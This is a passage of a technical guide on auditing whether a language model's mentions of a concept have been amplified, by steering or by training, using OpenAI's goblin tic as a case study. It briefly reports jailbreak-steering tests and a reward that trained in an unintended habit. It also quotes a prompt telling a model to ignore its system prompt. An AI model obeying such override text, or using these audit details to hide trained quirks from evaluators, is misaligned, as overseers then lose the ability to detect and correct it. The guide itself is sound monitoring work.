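| 0.5 | 3.99% | 2.13 | 4,800 |

These are shares of words, not of responses, so they aren't intrusion rates. Scherbakov and colleagues call their prompts neutral, but mean only that the prompts don't favour the concept over its opposite. Each prompt is on the concept's theme, which is why the concept's words are so common even without steering. A concept that is naturally rare on unrelated prompts could rise by a very different proportion.

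The average steering score, which combines the concept's presence with relevance and fluency, rose from 1.19 to 1.33 and then only to 1.35 at the highest strength, while the share of concept words kept growing. The score may have levelled off partly because strong steering damages the text. At α = 0.5 and each model's best layer, 16.6% of Qwen's responses were highly repetitive when steered towards the concept, and 47.0% when steered towards its opposite. For Gemma, the figures were 0.6% and 1.9%. An auditor calibrating on Qwen at that strength might therefore be testing how well the procedure detects broken text, so lower strengths are more useful.

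### Null runs

A procedure that reports a rise in every steered model may also report one when nothing has changed. A null run checks for this, and the simplest kind compares a model with itself using different random seeds. Richter and colleagues did this 24 times for each of three models, with up to 4,000 samples per run, and the share of false alarms stayed below 5%. That means at most one false alarm in 24 runs, which is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. The mathematical guarantee behind their test is stronger evidence than the experiment. An auditor whose test has no such guarantee needs about 450 null runs to estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within 2 points, which is practical only if the audits are redrawn from stored responses.

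Another null run steers the model in a random direction with a push of the same size. Any push disturbs the model, which alone may change the length of its answers or its choice of words. Scherbakov and colleagues included this control when they tested whether steering could stop jailbreaks, in which an attacker adds text that makes the model comply with a harmful request. They scored the responses for harmfulness from 0 to 1 and steered at α = 0.5.

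| Model | No steering | Safety directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

In Qwen, random pushes produced a third of the reduction that the safety directions did. Without this control, the whole reduction would have looked like an effect of safety concepts. In Llama, random pushes did almost nothing, so the control has to use the same model and strength as the concept push. If a lighthouse test shows a rise after a random push, it is detecting general disturbance.

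Steering towards an unrelated concept, such as violins, checks whether the test is specific to lighthouses. The two concepts need to have dissimilar directions. In Qwen, the directions for warmth and empathy had a cosine similarity of 0.94, so steering towards one would largely steer towards the other. The typical similarity between warmth and the other concepts was 0.16.

Steering affects every response, but a habit learned in training may appear only under certain system prompts, so a steered control doesn't test whether the audit would find such a habit. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models on four behaviours, including goblin mentions, under 15 system prompts. The more the training prompt's effect on the model's activations differed from the default prompt's, the more the behaviour stayed confined to the training prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for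 a Llama model. An auditor who suspects that a habit came from training should therefore also fine-tune an open model to mention lighthouses under one unusual persona, and check whether the mentions appear under the planned set of system prompts.

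## A deployed case: goblins in OpenAI's models

Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI investigated why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Its staff had access to the live traffic, training data and reward signals, which an outside auditor lacks. They concluded that the cause was a training reward that had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Nobody had clamped a goblin feature or steered the model. OpenAI published its account on 29 April 2026, with enough figures to reconstruct most of the measurement but not to check all of it.

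Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Tragic little digital swamp creature". A word list for "goblin" and "gremlin" would catch the first phrase but miss the second.

### The first count

Users complained that GPT-5.1, released on 12 November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked the team to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The check would probably have left out both words if the researcher had not noticed them.

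OpenAI tested the suspicion about goblins on ChatGPT's traffic, where one researcher's chats are too few to affect the total. This test was useful because a suspicion that starts with a few chance encounters is often a false alarm.

The text of OpenAI's account contains only these relative changes. Press reports put the absolute rates at about 0.04% for GPT-5 Thinking and 0.12% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The text doesn't confirm those figures, but they are consistent with the 175% rise, which multiplies a rate by 2.75: 0.12% divided by 2.75 is 0.044%, which rounds to 0.04%. The text also doesn't state the unit. If the rates are shares of responses, as the calculations below assume, goblins went from appearing in about one answer in 2,500 to about one in 830. Somebody who reads 20 answers a day would have seen a goblin mentioned roughly every four months before the update and every six weeks after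 it.

According to the sample-size formula, an outside auditor would have needed about 19,600 responses from each model for an 80% chance of detecting that change, and more if the responses clustered by prompt. Those samples would contain about 8 goblins from the old model and 24 from the new one. With 3,000 responses per model, as in the lighthouse audit, the counts would be about one and four. Detecting a 52% rise in gremlins would have taken about 183,000 responses from each model if they also started at 0.04%.

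### What else changed in November

OpenAI compared ChatGPT before and after a launch, so things other than the model could also have changed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the launch announcement, describes the most used version, GPT-5.1 Instant, as warmer and more conversational by default, and reports that its playfulness often surprised early testers. OpenAI also made ChatGPT's tone easier for users to adjust in the same release. Part of the 175% may therefore come from OpenAI's intended change of tone, and part from users who switched to a more playful setting. The published figures are not enough to separate these parts.

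The traffic also includes people who asked about goblins, for instance for a fantasy game, so OpenAI's figure is not an intrusion rate. These legitimate mentions make the relative rise look smaller than it was. Suppose half of GPT-5's goblin answers were legitimate and the rate of legitimate answers stayed at 0.02%. When the total rose from 0.04% to 0.11%, a factor of 2.75, the rate of unwanted goblins would have risen from 0.02% to 0.09%, a factor of 4.5.

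GPT-5 may not have been a clean reference model either. A blogger's search of their own chats (Ace Linguist, 2026) suggests that the goblins and gremlins arrived with GPT-4o, well before GPT-5. One person's chats can't establish a rate, but if the habit began before GPT-5.1, as OpenAI thinks possible, the 175% figure understates the difference from a model without it.

### The breakdown by personality

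The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and users noticed it too. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 quoted a chat that mentioned goblins three times in four messages, including "hiding exclusions like little goblins". The user estimated that the word came up in over half of conversations.

OpenAI then split its traffic by the personality that users had selected. The earlier comparison, in which "Nerdy" mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as everything else, comes from its 2.5% share of responses and 66.7% share of goblin mentions. If s is a personality's share of responses and g is its share of mentions, its rate is g/s times the average, and the rate for everything else is (1 − g)/(1 − s) times the average. Dividing one by the other gives

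$$\frac{g/s}{(1-g)/(1-s)} = \frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

The calculation doesn't need an absolute rate, which OpenAI doesn't report. However, it compares mentions, not responses that contain a mention. If answers that mention goblins averaged two mentions under Nerdy and one under other settings, the share of answers mentioning goblins would be 39 times as high under Nerdy, not 78.

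So some users can see goblins often even when the average rate is tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.12% of all answers still contained a goblin, which would mean about 3.2% of answers under Nerdy and 0.04% of the rest. A conversation with 20 replies would then have a 48% chance of containing at least one goblin under Nerdy, and a chance of less than 1% otherwise. If pants2 had selected Nerdy, "over half" is quite believable.

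OpenAI argues from the breakdown that if a broad internet trend were the cause, the mentions would have been spread more evenly. Ace Linguist had proposed such a trend, pointing to Tumblr users who call themselves goblins. That might explain where the model learned the usage, but not why two thirds of the mentions came from 2.5% of responses.

Two simpler explanations than training could also explain the breakdown. People who want a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy, and the Nerdy system prompt calls for "playful use of language", which encourages odd metaphors. Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 under each personality helps test both explanations. The magazine PC Gamer reported these changes in goblin mentions from an OpenAI chart; the last column restates them as multiples.

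| Personality | Change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

If the Nerdy prompt and the people using it stayed much the same between the two models, neither can account for a 40-fold rise. The table also shows roughly how much they contributed under GPT-5.2. If the rest of the traffic rose as much as Default did, Nerdy's rate was then about 78 × 1.64 / 39.8 = 3.2 times that of everything else. If the rest rose as much as Friendly did, it was about 7 times. The prompt and its users may therefore explain a three- to sevenfold gap, and something new in GPT-5.4 explains how the gap grew to 78-fold. This assumes that OpenAI's traffic shares describe GPT-5.4, as the order of its account suggests.

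An auditor who tested only the Professional personality would have reported that goblins were in decline.

### Retiring Nerdy

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Losing Nerdy's mentions would by itself cut the total by about two thirds, or slightly less if many Nerdy users moved to Quirky.

This drop complicates the comparison with the next model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026 and which never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI plotted weekly averages of goblins and gremlins in live traffic and found another increase over GPT-5.4, even with Nerdy left out. A comparison with GPT-5.4's total from before mid-March could easily have hidden this increase. The rate outside Nerdy would have had to rise 2.9-fold just to match that total, so a doubling would have looked like a drop of about a third.

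GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. After its employees noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, so anyone can run the same model on the same prompts both ways. The difference would measure how much the instruction suppresses the habit, but not how much training had increased it.

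### Tracing the habit to a reward

To find out why the goblins appeared, OpenAI examined its records of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The investigators used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

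Comparing answers to the same task removes the differences between tasks, so a few fantasy-themed tasks can't create the result. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI doesn't give. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, 16 or more of 21 independent datasets would favour them about once in 75 tries. OpenAI picked this signal out from several, so that would be modest evidence, although it already suspected its personality training before it looked. With a hundred datasets, the same percentage would practically rule out chance. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the advantage, and a reward that slightly favours goblins in most datasets could have less effect than one that strongly favours them in a few.

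The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves. Answers with goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in an otherwise identical answer and scoring both versions, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. Either way, training on that reward would make goblins more common, which is enough to explain the Nerdy figures.

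The reward alone doesn't explain the goblins in other settings, because OpenAI applied it only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. The investigators therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without that prompt. As the rate with the prompt rose, the rate without it rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

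These parallel curves are hard to reconcile with the persona chart, where mentions rose 40-fold under Nerdy and only 1.6-fold under Default. The curves follow samples during training, while the chart compares live traffic for two finished models, and later training may have reduced mentions more in some settings than in others. The discrepancy, which OpenAI doesn't discuss, leaves the extent of the transfer uncertain, even if the direction is clear.

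Experiments by Zhao and colleagues make such a transfer plausible. They first trained a small model so that, on ordinary web text, it responded to a playful system prompt much as it did with no system prompt. Then they trained a habit under the playful prompt and measured how much more common it was there than under other prompts. The gap was smaller with the first step than without it: 51.3 rather than 61.9 percentage points for goblins, and 5.6 rather than 26.0 for agreeing with users' wrong solutions. Habits therefore seem to spread further from a persona that stays close to the ordinary assistant, though the effect was small for goblins. The experiment is only a partial analogue of the OpenAI case because these models learned from example answers, not from a reward.

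OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, and OpenAI used some model-written answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. This made the next model more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found what OpenAI calls "many" examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't give the size of the dataset or the share of such examples in earlier datasets, so readers can't judge whether there were enough to matter.

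### Raccoons, pigeons and frogs

The same investigation counted trolls and ogres as tics, along with the raccoons and pigeons mentioned earlier, but not most mentions of frogs. Somebody has to read the hits for a word before adding it to the detector, because legitimate uses make a rise in the tic harder to detect. Suppose mentions of goblins rise from 0.04% to 0.12% of responses while mentions of frogs, mostly in answers about actual frogs, stay at 0.2% (an invented figure). The hit rate of a detector for either word would rise from about 0.24% to 0.32%. Detecting that rise takes about 68,600 responses from each model, compared with 19,600 for goblins alone.

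OpenAI doesn't describe how it decided which uses were legitimate. Wu and colleagues, in their review of verbal tics, recommend giving annotators examples of both appropriate use and errors, and reporting how often the annotators agreed and which cases they couldn't resolve. Those figures would matter here because many cases fall between a troll in an answer about online arguments, which is ordinary English, and a troll in an answer about tax forms, which probably isn't.

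### What a battery would have caught

The habit became obvious in GPT-5.4 because OpenAI could split live traffic by personality. A battery of neutral prompts could have revealed it before the release if someone had run it under the Nerdy prompt. At the illustrative rate of 3.2%, GPT-5.4 would have given about 10 answers that mentioned goblins to 300 prompts with one answer each. GPT-5.2, at a fortieth of that rate, would most likely have given none. Under the default prompt, both models would probably have given none, and the test would have missed the habit in GPT-5.4.

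In November, goblins were too rare for a battery of ordinary size to count them usefully. A battery would have made the comparison fairer, though, because both models would have answered the same requests under the same settings, and OpenAI could have run a very large one. It already estimates rates this small for other purposes. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to predict that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy. The remaining 0.047% is close to GPT-5's reported goblin rate. OpenAI therefore had the means to measure goblins before a release, but it would first have had to think of checking for that word.

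An automatic count of every word would include "goblin" without anyone having to think of it first. With a million answers from each model, the reported rates would give about 400 occurrences of "goblin" before the update and 1,200 after. The z-score would be about 20, far above the threshold even after a Bonferroni correction for 100,000 words. But GPT-5.1 was meant to sound different, so many harmless words would also pass the threshold. Keeping only words whose rate had at least doubled would shorten the list, and a person reading it would probably notice "goblin".

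Live traffic contains long conversations, users' own custom instructions and combinations of settings that an auditor wouldn't think to try, and no battery can fully match that range. But the traffic has to come from before the public knows about the problem. In late April, after the Codex instruction had attracted attention online, people began trying to get the model to say the word, so a goblin count from that week would include their attempts.

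This affects the one confirmation from outside OpenAI. LM Arena, a website where visitors compare models, posted a plot of how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, quotes Arena's statement, which gives no rates but confirms the phenomenon and adds that Arena had no instruction against gremlins. The plot is useful evidence because Arena's visitors didn't use ChatGPT's personalities, so the Nerdy prompt can't have caused what they saw. But successive models answered different visitors' requests, and for GPT-5.5, released only days before, some of those requests may have been about goblins.

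### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a confidence interval for the 175% rise. If OpenAI sampled 100,000 responses before the launch and 100,000 after, with rates of about 0.04% and 0.11%, the 95% interval would run from a rise of about 90% to one of about 295%. With a million responses in each period, it would run from about 145% to 208%. For gremlins, 100,000 responses in each period and the same starting rate would give an interval from 2% to 127%, which barely excludes no change. The true intervals may be very narrow, depending on how much of ChatGPT's far larger traffic OpenAI sampled.

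The detector is also undocumented. Wu and colleagues ask anyone who reports such a rate to describe the matching rule, including how it handles inflected forms and repeated hits. A search for the literal word "goblin" makes few false matches, so the usual worry about a generous judge hardly applies. It is a bigger problem that we don't know how many of the matches were out of place. Wu and colleagues also ask for response length. If GPT-5.1's answers were a fifth longer, that alone would raise the share of responses containing a rare word by about a fifth. This would account for a small part of the rise in "goblin" but more than a third of the rise in "gremlin".

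Only OpenAI can inspect the reward signals, so readers have to rely on its explanation of the cause. That explanation fits the persona figures, the comparison of answers and the rise during training, and there is no sign that anyone altered the model's activations. The most direct test would be to train the same model again with only the Nerdy reward removed, but OpenAI reports no such run. In later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data, so if goblins disappear from a later model, it will be unclear which change was responsible.

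## Using prompts close to the concept

An outside auditor would have needed about 19,600 responses from each model to detect the November 2025 rise in mentions of goblins, because almost no answers to ordinary requests mention them. Answers to requests about fairy tales would have mentioned goblins far more often. Such a request is an adjacent cue, a prompt on a subject close to the concept, where mentioning the concept is plausible but not required. An amplification that is barely measurable on neutral prompts can greatly change the answers to an adjacent cue, so a few dozen responses may be enough to detect it.

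### The same push on two prompts

If a concept appears in a share p of responses, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 27% has −1, and a rate of 0.09% has −7. The simplest model of an amplification adds the same push, δ, to the log-odds on every prompt:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \delta$$

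Here p is the reference model's rate and p′ the served model's. With a push of +2, the results on an unrelated prompt and an adjacent one look like this:

| Prompt | Reference rate | Served rate | Difference | Responses needed from each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.09% | 0.67% | 0.58 points | 1,800 |
| Adjacent | 27% | 73% | 46 points | 15 |

The odds rise 7.4-fold in both rows. The sample sizes differ because nearly every response to the unrelated prompt is a miss, whichever model wrote it, so each response does little to distinguish the models. (The 15 comes from a normal approximation, and an exact test needs about 20.) *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* describes the same difficulty. Steering can make a concept's words more probable but still too rare to turn up in samples, so a rate based on samples looks almost constant.

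A push of +2 is large. A push of only +0.82 is enough to raise the rate of lighthouses from 0.4% to 0.9%, and the next table shows the effect of that same push on prompts with other reference rates.

| Reference rate | Served rate | Responses needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.9% | 4,050 |
| 2% | 4.4% | 830 |
| 10% | 20% | 190 |
| 30% | 49% | 98 |
| 50% | 69% | 97 |
| 80% | 90% | 190 |
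| 95% | 98% | 740 |

A small push δ changes a reference rate p by about δp(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. For a larger push, lower reference rates are better because they leave the rate more room to rise. With a push of +2, a cue with a 10% reference rate needs about 22 responses from each model, while one with an 80% rate needs about 54. Reference rates between about 10% and 50% therefore work well for both mild and strong amplifications.

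### Evidence for an equal push

The equal push is an assumption, and the best support for it comes from an experiment on personas. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether various statements were something it would say. They placed up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, before the question, and they also steered the model towards that persona. Then they fitted one formula to the share of answers that matched the persona:

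$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here m is the steering magnitude, N is the number of examples, b is the starting log-odds, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. The examples act as a cue, and the steering term adds the same amount regardless of the number of examples. Predictions for steering magnitudes left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula also predicted how many examples the persona's answers needed to reach 50%, and steering towards the persona lowered that number.

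The experiment scored a single "yes" or "no", used only concepts with two sides, and fitted averages over many questions, so it differs from checking for a lighthouse in a free-text answer. The formula held only for moderate steering, between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The effect of steering also varies much more between individual prompts than the averages suggest. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured steering effects as changes in the log-odds between two possible answers. The average effect was in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of samples moved the opposite way, depending on the type of prompt used to make the vector. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had found that in many datasets almost half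 of the inputs moved the wrong way. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found that steering was more reliable where the training examples for a vector differed from their opposites in a consistent direction. A concrete object like a lighthouse may well be easier to represent with one direction than a personality trait, but we shouldn't assume that it is.

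A first-order approximation shows why the push depends on the prompt. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, writes the change in the model's output scores as

$$\Delta \ell \approx \alpha\, J(h)\, d$$

Here d is the feature's direction, α is the strength, and J(h) describes how sensitive the scores are to small changes in the activations h. Those activations depend on the text so far, so the same added vector can raise the score for "lighthouse" a lot after one sentence and hardly at all after another. The vector changes the scores equally across prompts only if J(h)d is the same for every prompt.

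### Clamping on near prompts

A clamp breaks the assumption even if the model responds identically everywhere. Because it sets the feature to a fixed value, it adds less when the cue has already activated the feature, and it lowers the feature when the cue has pushed it above that value. Duan added directions instead of clamping features for this reason.

In the invented example below, one unit of the lighthouse feature adds 1 to the log-odds. The steering vector adds two units everywhere, and the clamp holds the feature at two units.

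| Cue | Feature without steering | Reference rate | With steering vector | With clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 0.09% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Distant | 0.5 | 4.7% | 27% | 18% |
| Near | 1.5 | 27% | 73% | 38% |
| Direct | 3 | 73% | 95% | 50% |

An auditor who tested the clamped model only with direct cues would conclude that somebody had suppressed lighthouses, even though the model mentions them seven times as often as it should on unrelated prompts. This problem arises mainly with mild clamps. In the Golden Gate experiment, the clamp held the feature at ten times its highest natural value, so even the strongest cue would have reduced the amount the clamp added by only about a tenth.

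A cue can also be too direct to reveal the effect of any kind of steering. If the auditor asks what guides ships into a harbour at night, both models will answer "a lighthouse" nearly every time. Bigelow and colleagues saw the same ceiling effect after giving a model many persona examples, when it matched the persona almost every time at all steering magnitudes.

### Building a ladder of cues

Because nobody knows in advance which cue will leave enough room, the auditor writes a series of them, from distant to near:

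1. Choose four or five distances from the concept, called rungs, and write about ten differently worded prompts for each.
2. Collect about 20 responses to each prompt from the reference model, and estimate the rate on each rung.
3. Adjust the prompts until at least two rungs have reference rates between about 10% and 50%.
4. Build similar ladders for several neighbouring concepts.
5. Freeze all the ladders, discard the trial responses, and collect fresh ones from both models.
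6. Calculate the shift in log-odds on each rung, and resample whole prompts to get its interval.

The trial responses have to be discarded for the same reason as the screening responses of the neutral battery. Here, reusing them would cause the opposite error, because chance hits would inflate the reference rate and make an amplification look smaller than it is.

If a model gives h hits in n responses, the estimated shift is the difference between the two models' log-odds:

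$$\hat\delta = \log\frac{h_S}{n_S-h_S} - \log\frac{h_R}{n_R-h_R}$$

When responses are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{h_S}+\frac{1}{n_S-h_S}+\frac{1}{h_R}+\frac{1}{n_R-h_R}}$$

The invented results below use 200 responses from each model on each rung.

| Example cue | Reference rate | Served rate | Shift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a lonely job | 4% | 8% | 0.74 | 0.45 |
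| Name a building that stands by itself | 14% | 27% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Name something you might see on a rocky coast | 35% | 55% | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| What guides ships into a harbour at night? | 97% | 99% | 1.12 | 0.82 |

The two middle rungs supply most of the evidence. The last rung shows the largest shift, but that figure depends on just eight responses without a lighthouse, six from one model and two from the other. Similar shifts on several rungs are consistent with an equal push on each. If the shift shrinks steadily as the cues get closer to the concept, as it would under a mild clamp, the auditor should rely more on the distant rungs and expect a larger effect on neutral prompts.

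### Why each rung needs several wordings

Small changes in wording can have a larger effect than the amplification. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports how likely an unsteered Qwen model was to answer "apple" to five very similar requests.

| Request | Probability of "apple" |
|---|---|
| Name a word | 97% |
| Name a noun, any noun | 35% |
| Say a word | 21% |
| Pick a random word | 2.4% |
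| Name the first word that comes to mind | 2.1% |

The gap between the first request and "Pick a random word" is 7.2 in log-odds, nearly nine times the push in the lighthouse example. If the auditor gave the two models slightly different wordings, the wording alone could make an amplification appear or hide a real one. Even with identical wordings, the results from a ladder with one prompt per rung would depend heavily on which prompt the auditor wrote for each rung.

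The choice of reference model matters just as much. When asked to name a word, Llama answered "apple" with a probability of only 0.01%, and its most likely answer was "Cloud". Anyone using Llama as the reference for Qwen would conclude that someone had greatly amplified apples in Qwen. A competitor's model can give a rough natural rate on neutral prompts, but it may be useless when the prompt asks for a single word.

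Control ladders help with this problem. For lighthouses, the auditor might build ladders for windmills, castles and harbours, with reference rates in the same range. If windmills and castles also shift by about 0.8, the served model probably mentions picturesque buildings more often in general. If harbours are the only control that shifts, the amplification may extend to other coastal subjects. Each control needs its own cues, because a one-word question allows only one answer. When "lighthouse" becomes a more common answer to "Name a building that stands by itself", "windmill" has to become rarer, so counting windmills there would exaggerate the contrast.

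### Choosing the kind of question

One-word choices suit the log-odds model best because each response contains a single decision. They also take little compute, and if the interface returns probabilities, one query per wording replaces the sampling. But a model often keeps giving the same answer, in which case ten samples reveal little more than one. The auditor should also ask every question that offers two options in both orders, because *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* suggests that some vectors encode a preference for the letter A or B as well as the intended behaviour, even when the training examples used both letters equally often.

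In free association, the auditor might ask for ten things that come to mind at the word "coast". A list gives the concept ten chances to appear, so the reference rate is higher than for a single word and may approach 100%. The concept's position in the list can still reveal a difference between the models. For example, both might list a lighthouse in 95% of responses, but one usually puts it first and the other sixth.

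Open stories also give the concept many chances to appear, so the same push can raise its rate more than it would for a single choice. Suppose a story has ten independent places where a lighthouse could appear, each with a chance of 3.1%, so that 27% of the reference model's stories contain one. A push of +2 at every place raises that share to 88%, while the same push on a single choice that starts at 27% raises it to 73%. Shifts calculated from stories are therefore not comparable with shifts calculated from single words, and the auditor should keep them on separate ladders. Prompts that failed the neutrality screening are a good source of story cues. "Write a story" was unusable in the neutral battery, but its lighthouse rate of about half is close to ideal for a ladder.

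Questions about the model itself became famous when Golden Gate Claude claimed to be the bridge. They are poor tests for a mild amplification, because an unaltered model almost never describes itself as a structure. If it called itself a lighthouse once in 10,000 answers, a push of 0.82 would raise the rate to about two in 10,000.

Asking the model directly which concept has been amplified works no better. In the introspection experiments, the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. When Qwen claimed to detect one but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time, so an auditor who got that answer would most likely be seeing a default. Correct answers became more common when the researchers first put the planted word into the model's own earlier reply, for instance replacing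 "Ok." with "Bread." At one layer, they rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, a shift of about 1.6 in log-odds. The added word was a cue very close to the concept, but an auditor could supply it only if they already suspected bread.

### The LessWrong goblin test

In April 2026, before OpenAI explained the goblin mentions in its models' responses, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong tried to elicit them with questions of this kind. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports the results. The user spent about an hour testing five GPT models and sampled each combination of prompt and model ten times. In separate prompts, the user asked the models to name a creature beginning with G, to give a favourite word that begins with g and ends with n, and to say what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. The table shows how many of the ten responses mentioned a goblin when there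 was no system prompt.

| Model | Creature with G | Favourite word, g to n | Fantasy conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the models by these answers gives a different order from ChatGPT's real traffic. In these answers, GPT-5.2 seems to have the goblin habit and GPT-5.5 doesn't. In real traffic, according to OpenAI's figures, goblins became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under most personalities, and more common again with GPT-5.5.

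The small sample is part of the explanation. Even with zero hits in ten responses, GPT-5.5's true rate of mentioning goblins on any one of these prompts could be as high as about 26%, since ten responses would all lack goblins about 5% of the time at that rate (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the habit had tripled the rate on the fantasy question from 1% to 3%, ten responses would still have contained no goblins 74% of the time.

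Chance doesn't explain the difference on the favourite-word prompt, though. GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0007 on an exact test. This difference is in the opposite direction to the one seen in traffic. GPT-5.5 answered "garden" nine times and "green" once, while GPT-5 answered "gumption" all ten times. The question measures which word the model picks from the few that fit the letters, so a newer model's preference for "garden" can hide a growing tendency to mention goblins. The habit that OpenAI's users complained about also appeared mostly in metaphors, and a question about favourite words gives the model no reason to write one.

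The creature prompt, copied from a social media message, has its own flaw. It tells the model to ignore its system prompt because "you know what to write", which one model could interpret as a hint about a running joke and another as an attempt at manipulation. When the author tried the prompt in the ChatGPT app, one reply included a rebuke for asking the model to ignore its instructions.

The author also ran the prompts with the Codex system prompt, which forbids irrelevant talk of goblins. None of the five models then mentioned goblins when asked for their favourite word. On a fourth question, whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 switched from "bad" in all ten responses to "good" in all ten. That question names the concept, so it can't measure how often the concept appears, but the switch shows how much the system prompt can change an answer about it.

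### What the author concluded about the cause

The author argued that if the goblins were an artifact of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape the reward, they should have shown up in these tests. They didn't, so the author leaned slightly towards another explanation, that the goblins came from a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

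OpenAI then traced the habit to a training reward for its Nerdy personality, so the argument against a training artifact failed. The mistake was to expect a trained habit to appear in short questions with no persona. The second guess was closer because the habit did depend strongly on the persona, but the persona responsible was Nerdy, not a coding one. The post also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who had suggested that raters liked goblin-like imagery and that some quirk of training had exaggerated their approval. According to a later note under the post, he seems to have been right. He was right that training rewarded a style, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention raters who liked goblin-like imagery.

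Two replies to the post show how much the context mattered. One user tried for a few minutes to get goblins from GPT-5.5 and got none. Another had asked for a wry sense of humour in their settings and told the model that they enjoyed the goblins, after which goblins and tiny hats appeared "every other turn". Neither user reported a rate, but the same model could have produced both results.

### From adjacent cues to an intrusion rate

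Prompts close to a concept can help identify it as a candidate for testing, but its intrusion rate should be estimated with neutral prompts. A rise in lighthouse mentions from 35% to 55% on coastal questions makes lighthouses a good candidate. Those mentions are not intrusions, because the questions suggested them, and they can't be used to estimate how often lighthouses will appear in advice about tax returns. New training text about the coast could have caused the same rise without affecting tax advice.

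Results on close prompts can be used to predict the intrusion rate on neutral prompts. In the ladder above, the two middle rungs give a combined shift of 0.82, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.1 if all responses are independent. Applying this interval to a natural rate of 0.4% gives a predicted intrusion rate of about 0.7% to 1.2%. The prediction is useful for planning the neutral test, but it depends entirely on the push being equal across prompts and ignores the variation between wordings. It would be too low for a mild clamp and too high for a habit confined to coastal subjects.

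The cues also save responses only when the list of suspected concepts is short. With cues at a reference rate of 30%, detecting the lighthouse push takes 98 responses from each model, compared with 4,050 on neutral prompts. But each concept needs its own cues, while the same neutral responses can be used to test every concept. With more than about 40 equally rare concepts, the neutral battery takes fewer responses in total, and the auditor doesn't have to write the ladders.

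When a ladder shows no shift, that result applies only to the cues and settings tested. A useful report includes the largest shift consistent with the data, the system prompt, and every wording tried, so that anyone who suspects that another persona would show a shift can run the same ladder with that persona.

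## What a raised rate says about its cause

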